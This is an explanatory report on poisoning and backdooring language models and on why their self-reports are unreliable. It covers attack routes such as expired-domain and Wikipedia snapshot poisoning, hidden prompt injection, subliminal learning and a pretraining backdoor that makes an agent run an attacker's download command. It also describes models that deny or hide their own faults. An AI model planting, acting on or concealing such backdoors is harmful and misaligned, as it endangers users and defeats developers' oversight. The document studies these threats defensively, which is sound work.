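# Whether AI systems can be manipulated or poisoned, and why they may not report their own faults

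## How AI systems can be altered, and what a self-report is

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do agents, which search the web, write code or send email on a user's behalf. People can tamper with the text such a system learns from, the stored numbers that training produces, or the documents the system reads while it works. A system that has been tampered with often behaves normally in tests, and it may answer "no" when asked whether it has a hidden fault.

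Research on these attacks predates chatbots. In 2013 and 2014 researchers showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a neural network mislabel a picture. Work on planting hidden behaviours in neural networks through their training data followed in 2017.

### From web pages to a working assistant

The program is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that each combine numbers from the layer before and pass on a result. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). During training, the network makes a prediction, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. A large model has billions of weights. They stay fixed once training ends, and the file that holds them is, for practical purposes, the model. Activations are the intermediate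 numbers that the network computes while it processes an input, and they change with each new input. Since nobody wrote the model's behaviour as rules, nobody can find a planted rule by reading the weights as a programmer might read source code.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Most companies don't publish their training text, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one model family from start to finish. Its pretraining mix contained about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), of which 76.1 per cent came from web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the internet, 13.6 per cent from academic PDFs and 6.9 per cent from computer code. The team began with 252.6 billion web documents. It discarded about 85 per cent of them with filters for spam, odd lengths, stray symbols, repetition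 and languages other than English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. Such filters catch junk, but a page written carefully to influence a model has a fair chance of getting through, because it is fluent, original and of ordinary length.

Anyone who can publish a web page can add text to a model's pretraining data without the developer's knowledge, and whatever the model learns from that text can pass into every product later built on the model. Pretraining data can run to trillions of tokens, but in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) needed only 250 documents to alter models of every size they tried.

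A freshly pretrained model continues text but makes a poor assistant. Asked a question, it may well produce five more questions. Post-training fixes that, usually in several steps, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model saw in training, defines compactly:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses, with the same next-token prediction as before.
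- Direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of responses to one prompt, one of them marked as the better.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets the model attempt a task, such as a maths problem, and rewards attempts that pass a fixed rule-based check.

An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's comparisons to train a second model, which then hands out the rewards.

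Several groups besides the developer's own staff can influence this stage. An attacker could infiltrate outside contractors, though Souly and colleagues add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning web data. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student can learn faults in those outputs. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model with their own examples. In reinforcement learning, whoever writes the check that scores the model's outputs decides what it learns to produce. Changes at this stage directly affect the model's behavior. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists effects including hidden backdoors, weakened safeguards, and models that refuse too much or too little.

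A model can also be altered after it is finished. If a developer releases the weights openly, anyone can download them, change them and upload the result. An adapter, a small set of added weights, can change a model's behaviour without full retraining, and people trade adapters freely online. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) treats shared adapters and merged weights (files that combine several models or add-ons) as a separate route for tampering. With a closed model, only the developer and whoever hosts it can reach the weights, unless somebody breaks in.

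When a model is in use, it works from text called the context. This usually begins with instructions from the company that built the application, followed by the user's message and perhaps web pages, emails, search results or the output of other programs. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that the model produces before its answer and reads back as it continues. The user adds text to the context openly, as does the author of any page the assistant fetches. Changing the context does not change the weights, and the effect normally lasts only as long as the conversation, unless the application saves notes to a memory for use in later conversations.

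### The vocabulary of tampering

Data poisoning means putting material into a model's training data to change what the model learns. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, for example, and volunteers undo most vandalism, but training sets use periodic snapshots of the site, not the live pages. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that an attacker who can predict when the snapshot will reach a page can edit that page just beforehand. Even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later, the bad version stays in the training set.

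A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. In ScienceAlert, AI professor Seyedali Mirjalili imagines a chatbot that answers questions about a public figure normally but insults her when the question contains a rare code word. In a system that sorts pictures, the trigger can be a small white square. In principle, it can also be a topic or a kind of situation.

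An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often very slightly, so that an ordinary model gets it wrong. Making one requires no access to the model's training. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US standards agency NIST, cites the standard example, in which altered images led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. The attacker finds and exploits a weakness that training left in the model by accident.

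Prompt injection means instructions hidden in material a model reads, which the model follows as if its user had given them. Suppose a traveller asks an assistant to compare three hotels, and one hotel's web page carries a line, in white text on a white background, telling AI systems to recommend it. Vassilev and colleagues trace the problem to a design fact: instructions and data reach the model through the same channel, as one run of text. (They call this variety "indirect", and use the bare term more widely, to cover users who try to override an application's instructions themselves.)

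Weight tampering changes a model's stored numbers directly, rather than through its training data. NIST calls this model poisoning. Its everyday form is a counterfeit model that people download. Mirjalili describes PoisonGPT, a deliberately compromised model that imitated the work of a real project, EleutherAI, and spread false information while appearing entirely normal.

A backdoor can enter a model through poisoned data or altered weights, and someone who examines only the finished model may be unable to tell which.

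### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, give a definition precise enough to calculate with. Take a set of prompts of some relevant kind, for example requests that the model ought to refuse. Write *c* for a prompt from that set, *s* for the trigger, and *c* + *s* for the prompt with the trigger added. The model has a backdoor if two conditions hold:

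$$P(\text{bad behaviour} \mid c + s) \ge \alpha$$

$$P(\text{bad behaviour} \mid c) \le \lambda$$

with α much larger than λ. In words, the bad behaviour appears at a rate of at least α with the trigger and at most λ without it. The rate with the trigger is the attack success rate.

Let α be 0.9 and λ be 0.001. An assessor who doesn't know the trigger and runs 1,000 ordinary prompts from the set should expect at most one bad answer (1,000 × 0.001). Even at that upper limit, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times) of seeing none. Adding the trigger to the same prompts should produce at least 900 bad answers. An honest model that errs once in a thousand prompts gives the same result on the ordinary test, so the count of bad answers on that test does not distinguish the two models.

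A bigger test would not help much. If the trigger is a phrase that turns up by accident in one prompt in a million, the assessor would need about 1.1 million prompts to expect a single triggered failure. By then, the model could also have made about 1,100 ordinary mistakes that look like the triggered one. Guessing the trigger is also difficult, because a backdoor can be precise. Souly and colleagues measure this precision as near-trigger accuracy, the share of prompts with a similar but different cue on which the model still behaves normally. Where that share is high, an assessor can try a phrase close to the trigger and see nothing unusual.

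Both rates are measured on the same set of prompts, so they depend on which prompts are chosen. If the planted behaviour concerns computer code, even a thousand questions about history would not test it. The formula also assumes that the trigger can be attached to a prompt. When the trigger is a situation, the same two rates still describe the backdoor, but the assessor has to construct the situation.

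### Three kinds of self-report

If testing from outside is so weak, it is tempting to ask the model about itself instead. A self-report is text in which a model describes its own behaviour, its internal states or the quality of its answer. A hypothetical coding assistant can illustrate the differences between these three subjects. It has a backdoor that makes it write programs with a security hole under a certain condition.

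One could ask an assistant whether it ever writes insecure code, and when. This is a question about its habits, so the reply can be checked by running the assistant many times and counting. The model can answer correctly only if training left it with usable information about its own conduct, and training may not do that. Shen and colleagues point to the "reversal curse", in which language models that learn a relation in one direction tend to fail at it in the other. Poisoned training teaches a model that the trigger leads to the bad code, but this doesn't teach it to start from the bad code and name the trigger. The poisoned models they asked could not do so. A vague reply such as "I sometimes make mistakes" is not evidence of self-knowledge, because it is true of every model.

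A question about internal states, such as whether the assistant's network was representing "security hole" while it wrote line 40, is instead checked by measuring the network's activations. Models learn from large amounts of human writing about thoughts and feelings, so they can fluently describe an inner state whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it. Researchers reserve the word "introspection" for self-reports that depend on the model's internal state and not only on what an outside reader could infer. Introspection therefore requires a path inside the network from the state to the words about it, and predicting human text well does not guarantee that such a path exists.

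Finally, someone could ask whether the program on the screen is safe, or whether the assistant followed its instructions in writing it. These questions concern one particular answer, and an assessor can check the reply against that answer and the record of how the assistant produced it. The reply can miss a fault for two reasons. The model may be unable to spot a security hole, for much the same reasons that it left the hole there. Or it may be able to spot the hole but not report it, because its training rewarded answers that looked successful and admitting the fault would have lowered its reward. Some developers have tried to address the second problem by asking the model for a confession, which is a separate report, written after an answer, on whether that answer broke instructions or cut corners.

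Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model might describe its habits correctly because it learned them as facts about itself, and still have no access to its activations. Deliberate tampering makes all three worse. The same weights produce both the behaviour and the report on it, so an attacker who can train a model to misbehave on cue can also train it to deny doing so.

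### The order of checks

That dependence is a good reason to leave the model's own account until last. An assessor first checks where the training data came from, who could edit it, and whether the files match the publisher's cryptographic hashes (short digital fingerprints of a file), a check that Vassilev and colleagues recommend. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since publication, but it cannot reveal a Wikipedia edit made before the snapshot was taken. Next, the assessor asks who supplied the examples and rewards for later training, and whether a behaviour planted earlier could have survived it. The assessor then examines the finished model's weights and activations, followed by the material the model reads in use. It makes sense to question the model only after these checks, ideally about things that one of them can confirm.

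Few people can carry out the whole sequence. Olmo 3 comes with its data and intermediate versions, so an outsider can start at the beginning. Most openly released models come only as weights, so inspection has to start there. When a model is available only through a company's interface, an outsider can usually do little more than send prompts and read replies, and has to rely on the company's documents for information about the data, training and weights.

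## How much poisoned text it takes to alter a model in pretraining

An assessor who starts with the training data needs to know roughly how much poisoned text to look for. Researchers used to state the amount as a share of the corpus. In a 2024 experiment, for instance, Zhang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could poison 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, and hardly anyone could write that much and get it all into the corpus. Large models therefore looked fairly safe simply because of their size.

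Souly and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2025, suspected that the poisoned share of the training data was the wrong thing to measure. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, Anthropic (the company that makes Claude) and two universities. Its pretraining experiments were the largest on poisoning up to then.

### Seventy-two models

The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that an influential 2022 study recommended as the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. The smallest model was therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

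Four model sizes and three doses make 12 combinations. Because bigger models are also trained on more text, the team trained the two smaller sizes again at each dose, on half and on double the usual amount of text, to measure the effect of extra clean data at a fixed model size. That added 12 combinations. The team ran all 24 three times with different random seeds, producing 72 models.

The poisoned text was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a certain cue and write normally otherwise. Gibberish is useful here because researchers can measure it in a pretrained model, before any post-training. A backdoor that makes an assistant obey harmful requests shows up only after post-training has taught the assistant to refuse them.

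To put a number on gibberish, the team used perplexity. If a text has *n* tokens, and the model gave the *i*-th token a probability of *p<sub>i</sub>* in light of the tokens before it, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gives every token a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. Fluent text scores low, and random tokens can score in the hundreds. The team had each model continue 300 passages, once with the cue and once without, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A rise of more than 50 with the cue meant that the text had become visibly incoherent.

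With 100 poisoned documents, no model learned the backdoor reliably. With 250, models of every size did, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The charts Anthropic published with its own account of the work suggest that the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. With 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model started to respond later than the other three, and its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with roughly 400 to 520 for the others. With 500 documents, the increases for the four sizes were much closer together, at about 355 to 460.

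### Why a count and a percentage disagree

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016 per cent of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest.

The largest model picked up the backdoor from just 250 poisoned documents. If poisoned text had needed to make up the same share of its training text as it did for the smallest model (0.0035 per cent), the attack would have taken about 5,400 documents, or 9.1 million tokens. For a corpus as big as Olmo 3's (5.9 trillion tokens), a fixed share would require roughly 123,000 documents, while a fixed count would still require 250, though nobody has tested either number at that scale. A fixed share would make each new generation of models harder to poison, whereas a fixed count would leave the attacker's work unchanged while giving the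 developer more and more text to check.

The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share of the training data because larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues point out, which may offset the dilution. Clean text probably also does little to undo what the model learned about the cue, because it never shows the cue followed by something sensible. The runs with half and double the clean text fit this explanation. In Anthropic's charts for the 600-million-parameter model, perplexity rises sharply after roughly 150 to 250 poisoned documents, regardless of the amount of clean text.

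### German on cue, and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also tested a subtler behaviour, in which the cue makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, they continued training a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and mixed in poisoned samples at rates from 0.1 to 5 per cent. After training on the same number of poisoned samples, models had about the same attack success rate, whatever the percentage.

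The number of poisoned samples per batch did make a difference. A model trains on text in batches and updates its weights after each one. When many poisoned samples fell into the same batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. The team guesses that learning it takes a certain number of separate updates. An attacker who scatters pages around the web would rarely have this problem, since few of the pages would end up in the same batch.

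The backdoor faded slowly when training continued on clean text. The team followed three models that had been trained on different data mixes for at least 1,700 further steps. The attack success rate declined at a different pace in each, and the team was not confident of any pattern. In another run, they trained Pythia on five fully poisoned batches near the end of its 143,000-batch schedule, then finished the schedule on clean data. The attack success rate fell quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Near-trigger accuracy, which the poisoning had lowered, climbed back almost to 1, so the backdoor became more precise as it weakened. On eight standard benchmarks, the poisoned model's scores differed from the original's by at most one percentage point.

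Fine-tuning needs much less data, which made it cheap to vary the clean portion over a wide range. Here the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the cue came with them. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples made very little difference to the amount of poison needed. They fitted a curve to the results, in which *n* is the size of the dataset and *k* the number of poisoned examples:

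$$\text{attack success rate} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

On this curve, a 50 per cent success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples when *n* is 1,000 and about 20 when *n* is 100,000, so an attacker needs only three or four more examples for a hundred times more data. The team warns that slightly different data could have produced a different formula, so the shape of the curve is more reliable than its constants. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch to German. The success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for every dataset size they tried.

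The order of poisoned and clean examples matters a good deal in fine-tuning. When all the poisoned examples came first and 100,000 clean ones followed, the attack success rate dropped to nearly zero.

A fall in test scores may be an unreliable sign of tampering, because fine-tuning on clean data can lower scores even more. The original Llama model answered 95 of 100 easy science questions correctly. A version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, answered 75 correctly, and a version fine-tuned without any poison answered only 50.

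### How far the 250 documents carry

The largest model in these experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the pretraining runs tested only backdoors that made models produce gibberish or switch to German. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for bigger models or more harmful behaviours, and adds that earlier researchers found backdoors in code and safety guardrails harder to plant than gibberish. The team also didn't put its models through realistic post-training. It ran a small simulation on Pythia, and at most 2,000 examples that taught the model to answer in English almost eliminated the German backdoor. Planting a backdoor that survives in a finished assistant could therefore take well over 250 poisoned documents.

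The team put its poison straight into the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get past the developer's collection and filtering. Olmo 3's filters discarded 85 per cent of web documents. If they had done so at random, an attacker would have had to publish nearly 1,700 pages for 250 to survive. But filters are designed to catch documents that break off into random symbols, so they would probably have discarded most of the gibberish documents. More of the German samples might have survived, because only about 300 of the roughly 2,000 tokens in each were German and the rest were ordinary English.

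In defence of publishing the result, Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting poisoned text into the corpus rather than producing enough of it. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could always make that page longer.

### Getting text into a corpus

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues investigated whether an attacker could actually alter training data. Hundreds of earlier papers had assumed that an attacker already could.

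They started with collections of captioned pictures, many of which are only lists of web addresses from which each user has to download the pictures. When a domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded the pictures on such old lists, they bought some of the expired domains, answered every request with an error message and kept a log. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

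"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that an attacker could have slipped a bad edit into 6.5 per cent of the English articles in a Wikipedia snapshot. For other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent. The estimates combine how accurately an outsider could predict when the snapshot would reach a given article with how long volunteers take to undo bad edits. In 18 months of public edit history, about 32 per cent of reversals took more than an hour. The researchers didn't edit Wikipedia themselves because they thought it would be unethical.

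The team admits that nobody would get near those figures in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and bans those who misbehave. They also chose the attacker's timing with hindsight. On the other hand, they allowed only one attempt per article, and a determined vandal could try again. The exact figure hardly matters here. Souly and colleagues cite the 6.5 per cent as equivalent to about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus, and even a thousandth of that share would exceed the 0.00016 per cent that sufficed in the 13-billion-parameter model.

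Some of these attacks have since become harder. After the team contacted them, the maintainers of six picture datasets published cryptographic hashes, so that a downloader can reject any picture that has changed. This check also rejects pictures that changed for innocent reasons. In one dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online after five years, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, presumably because site owners had resized or recompressed most of the others. For Wikipedia, the team suggested holding each snapshot back for a day and then applying the corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. The team estimated that volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day.

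Neither remedy is easy to apply to Common Crawl, because it has no trusted original to compare a page with and no volunteers monitoring its pages.

### Poison without a trigger

An attacker may want to spread misinformation rather than install a backdoor. In a January 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues replaced a small part of The Pile, a well-known training corpus, with medical misinformation written by another AI system. According to TechSpot, the text covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the work, describes one fabricated study of how safe it is to open a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

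Misinformation in just 0.001 per cent of the training tokens made the resulting model more likely to produce harmful medical text. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* gives the increase as 4.8 per cent. The effect is modest and much less dramatic than a model collapsing into gibberish, but it needs no trigger in the prompt, so any patient or doctor who asks about an affected subject can encounter it. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual benchmarks, including those developers use to judge medical models.

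The study measured poisoned text as a share of the training data, so it can't settle whether a fixed number of false articles would do the same damage to a larger model. They may do less, because a false claim about a common drug competes with every accurate page about that drug, and a larger corpus has more of those pages, whereas nothing in the clean data competes with a secret cue. The attacker's best targets would then be subjects with little accurate text.

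### What filters catch and what they miss

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, calls it impractical and prohibitively expensive to have experts screen data for poisoned text at this scale before training. Automatic filters catch junk, but they can miss a false medical article that is well written.

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. Their checker caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 per cent of the answers it flagged were harmful, so nearly one flag in five was false. This method is useful in medicine, where such databases exist, but it would not help with a backdoor in computer code.

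Both kinds of check rely on there being something wrong in the text. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described a case where nothing in the text is wrong, and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything besides three-digit numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

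An attacker who poisons web text may not have a copy of the model that will be trained on it, so the risk depends heavily on whether the trait passes between different models. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started training from different random weights, and offered a mathematical argument for why a shared starting point should matter. Two later papers support this finding. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested whether preferences for three animals passed between the open models OLMo and Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that skill at counting letters in words can pass from a teacher to a student built on the same base model. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 per cent for its control.

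Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) disagree in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. In thousands of trials on small models, they found transfer between models with different starting weights, training text and even architectures, though the effect was usually tiny. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of the students preferred the chosen animal more strongly than any control did, and the median gain among those students was 35 percentage points. When the two models differed in both starting weights and data order, only 19 per cent of the students beat every control, by a median of 0.8 points, although one gained 61. So a shared origin doesn't seem to be strictly necessary, but an attacker without one would be relying on luck.

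The two camps also disagree about whether the effect survives when all of a model's weights are trained, as they are in pretraining. Most of these experiments train only an adapter. Nief and colleagues found that the effect grew and then shrank as they enlarged the adapter, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one in its training, but in only 13 per cent with no system prompt, against 9 per cent before any training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer when training all the weights, but in a raw model with 160 million parameters, while Nief's team mainly used chat models with 4 to 7 billion. Both results may be right for the models tested. All of these teams fine-tuned existing models,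 so what such data would do when mixed into a pretraining corpus is still a guess.

Even so, an experiment by Tang and colleagues shows a limit of filtering. They counted how often particular numbers appeared in the teacher's output, then filled new lists with random numbers drawn at the same frequencies, keeping nothing else from the teacher. These lists produced 40 to 92 per cent of the effect in Pythia models and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo models. At least part of the signal therefore lies in statistics across thousands of documents, which a filter that judges documents one at a time cannot detect.

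Subliminal learning could happen by accident, but *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to hide information in training data deliberately, so that the owner of a dataset can prove that somebody trained a model on it. The owner chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, neither of which appears in the data. Any training text pushes a model's weights in some direction, and the owner can search for different text that pushes them in nearly the same direction as the secret would. A model trained on this substitute text learns the secret response to the secret prompt without having read either.

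The method worked in models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters, with less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens poisoned and no noticeable loss on benchmarks. The largest of these models was trained on 10 billion tokens, so at most 500,000 were poisoned, about the same amount as in the 250 documents of Souly and colleagues. A search of the corpus for the secret would find nothing. However, the owner has to know the other model's architecture and how it splits text into tokens. The secret response was a short run of random tokens, and the test was whether they appeared among the model's 20 most likely continuations, which is a much weaker result than making an assistant do something harmful. The search also picks text for its effect on the weights, so the text may not read like prose, and a fluency filter might remove it even if nobody knew its purpose.

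Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, who can examine the data and the model after the attacker has committed to a plan. That seems right when the poison is visible in the data. When the poison is number lists or substitute text, the defender can still examine the data but doesn't know what to look for, so checking who supplied it may work better than reading it.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

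In January 2024, computer scientists at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a tool artists can use to spoil training data. It alters pictures in ways people hardly notice. In its makers' own tests, image generators trained on many of these pictures learned to confuse one subject with another.

Poison Fountain, a protest campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to feed deliberately faulty material to the crawlers that collect training text for language models. The 250-document result may not apply to such campaigns, because it concerned a rare cue that no clean page contained. Protesters who want to make a model worse in general are competing with all the good text on the same subjects, as in the medical case, so the share of poisoned text probably matters for them. Developers can also learn what to block from a campaign that recruits in public.

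Nobody seems to have shown publicly that Nightshade, Poison Fountain or any other deliberate poisoning of pretraining data has changed a model in commercial use. (Websites built to influence chatbots' answers are different because a chatbot can read them live.) In 2023, Carlini's team looked for earlier attacks by checking two picture datasets for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures. They report a single match in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, a domain owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements. Souly and colleagues also state that they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from planted text to a finished assistant.

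This lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. An outsider who noticed something odd in a chatbot couldn't trace it to the pages responsible without access to the training text. An attacker who planted a successful backdoor would also have good reason to keep quiet about it, and ordinary users would see nothing unusual.

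## Whether a planted behaviour survives later training

A backdoor planted in pretraining threatens users only if it survives post-training. Souly and colleagues did not test this with realistic post-training, and two papers from 2024 had already reported results that seemed to conflict.

### Two answers from 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for instance by writing code with security holes. Some of these backdoors survived later safety training by further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In adversarial training, trainers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. This may have taught models to recognise the trigger better rather than to drop the behaviour.

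Hubinger's team planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) questioned whether a real attacker would have that kind of access, so they poisoned the pretraining text, where an outsider could plant material. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with poison making up 0.1 per cent of the data, and then turned them into chatbots with fine-tuning and preference training on clean data.

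The team tried four attacks. Three were meant to make the model respond to a trigger by writing gibberish, repeating confidential instructions from its context, or complying with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and biased the model towards a chosen product or a false claim. All but the harmful-request attack left a measurable effect, meaning only that the poisoned models differed from clean ones. The gibberish attack was the most persistent. Some models produced gibberish for up to 100 per cent of prompts with the trigger, and the attack still worked when only 0.001 per cent of the tokens (one million) were poisoned.

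Models from the harmful-request attack were no less safe than clean ones, even when given the trigger. They often produced incoherent text instead, so post-training had not removed all the effects of the poisoning. The team had trained its models on only about 5 per cent of a full corpus, and suggested that they might have been too weak to learn such a complicated behaviour. A more capable model might still learn a complicated, harmful behaviour in pretraining and keep it.

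### A backdoor that runs a command

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues, a team based mainly at Anthropic, reported such a case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They built agents that turn a user's request into a command and run it on the user's computer. Their backdoor makes the agent run a command that downloads and starts a program from the attacker's address. The attacker can replace that program at any time without changing the model again.

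The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1 per cent poison. It then post-trained them using only clean data, in three stages: supervised fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples of command-line work, general questions and safe answers; direct preference optimisation on safety comparisons; and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with an automatic check.

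They tested two triggers. One was a file path containing a particular company's name. Such paths could occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker would not need to add anything to the agent's input. The other was a rare string of characters, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads, such as a web page. The attack success rates after all post-training, averaged over three training runs, were as follows.

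| Parameters | Natural trigger, 32 tries | Natural trigger, one try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, one try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

For the 32-try figures, the team ran each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the command appeared at least once. If every try succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

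$$1 - (1 - p)^{32}$$

With *p* at 1.8 per cent, as for the largest model and the rare string, the formula gives 44 per cent, but the team measured only 10.5 per cent. The gap arises because *p* differs between prompts and between training runs. Suppose one prompt in ten sets off the command on a fifth of tries, and the other nine never do. The average single-try rate is then 2 per cent, but only about 10 per cent of prompts set off the command within 32 tries. Testing a hundred different prompts is therefore likely to reveal more than repeating one prompt a hundred times.

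The single-try rate is useful for judging the risk to a user who meets the trigger once. The other figure is useful for judging the risk from an attacker whose trigger reaches many users over many steps of work, since the attacker gets many tries and needs only one to succeed.

Results also varied widely around the averages from one training run to another. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the 32-try rate ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent across runs that differed only in their random seeds.

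Post-training made the backdoor easier to see. In the largest model, the 32-try rate for the natural trigger was 30.2 per cent after pretraining, 92.0 after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 after preference training and 92.7 after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues say the first rate was low because the pretrained model had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. A developer who checks only the pretrained model could therefore find a weak effect and wrongly assume that later training will weaken it further.

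Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 per cent with poisoned data and 58.3 per cent without it. On the final command-line test, the poisoned models exactly matched the reference answer 11.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.9 per cent for the clean model. Without the trigger, the fully trained poisoned agents produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples. Clean models never produced it, even with the trigger.

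### Rules and examples

The style of the poisoned text greatly affected the results. The figures above come from documents that state the rule in ordinary prose. The team also tried invented dialogues in which an assistant meets the trigger and runs the command, which is closer to what Zhang and colleagues had done. With dialogues, the largest model's 32-try rate for the natural trigger was 3.2 per cent, compared with 92.7 per cent with stated rules. For the rare string, it was 0.0 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent.

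Hu and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that dialogues teach a habit of response, while a stated rule is more like a fact. Post-training also consists largely of dialogues, which overwrite the habit by teaching other responses in similar situations. Post-training shows the model how to use its tools but doesn't contradict the rule, so the model can still act on the rule in a chat format that the poison never used.

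This is plausible, but the team did not test it separately. The rule documents also came in 50 writing styles, while the dialogues came in 20, so greater variety may account for some of the gap. Whatever the reason, the gap is a problem for filtering, because ordinary prose has no distinctive format to search for.

### The amount of poison

The main results came from poisoning 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, which is 100 million tokens in roughly 500,000 documents. That is about 240 times as much text as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

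Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts of poison with the largest model and the rare string. At 0.0005 per cent, or 500,000 tokens in 2,500 documents, the backdoor barely survived. With the trigger, the agent ran the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts over 32 tries, and the single-try rate was 0.07 per cent. It never ran the command without the trigger. With twenty times as much poison, the rate over 32 tries was slightly lower, at 0.8 per cent. The team attributes this to chance because it trained only one model at each of these lower doses.

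In all five runs with 250 poisoned documents, the finished agent never ran the planted command. A few hundred such documents can make a pretrained model produce gibberish, but nobody has shown that so few can make an agent run a planted command after later training.

These experiments do not settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters here. One 1.7-billion-parameter model, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, reached 20.8 per cent for the rare string. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens, with about ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged only 4.0 per cent. The results are too erratic to identify an amount of poisoned data that an attacker could rely on or a defender could consider safe.

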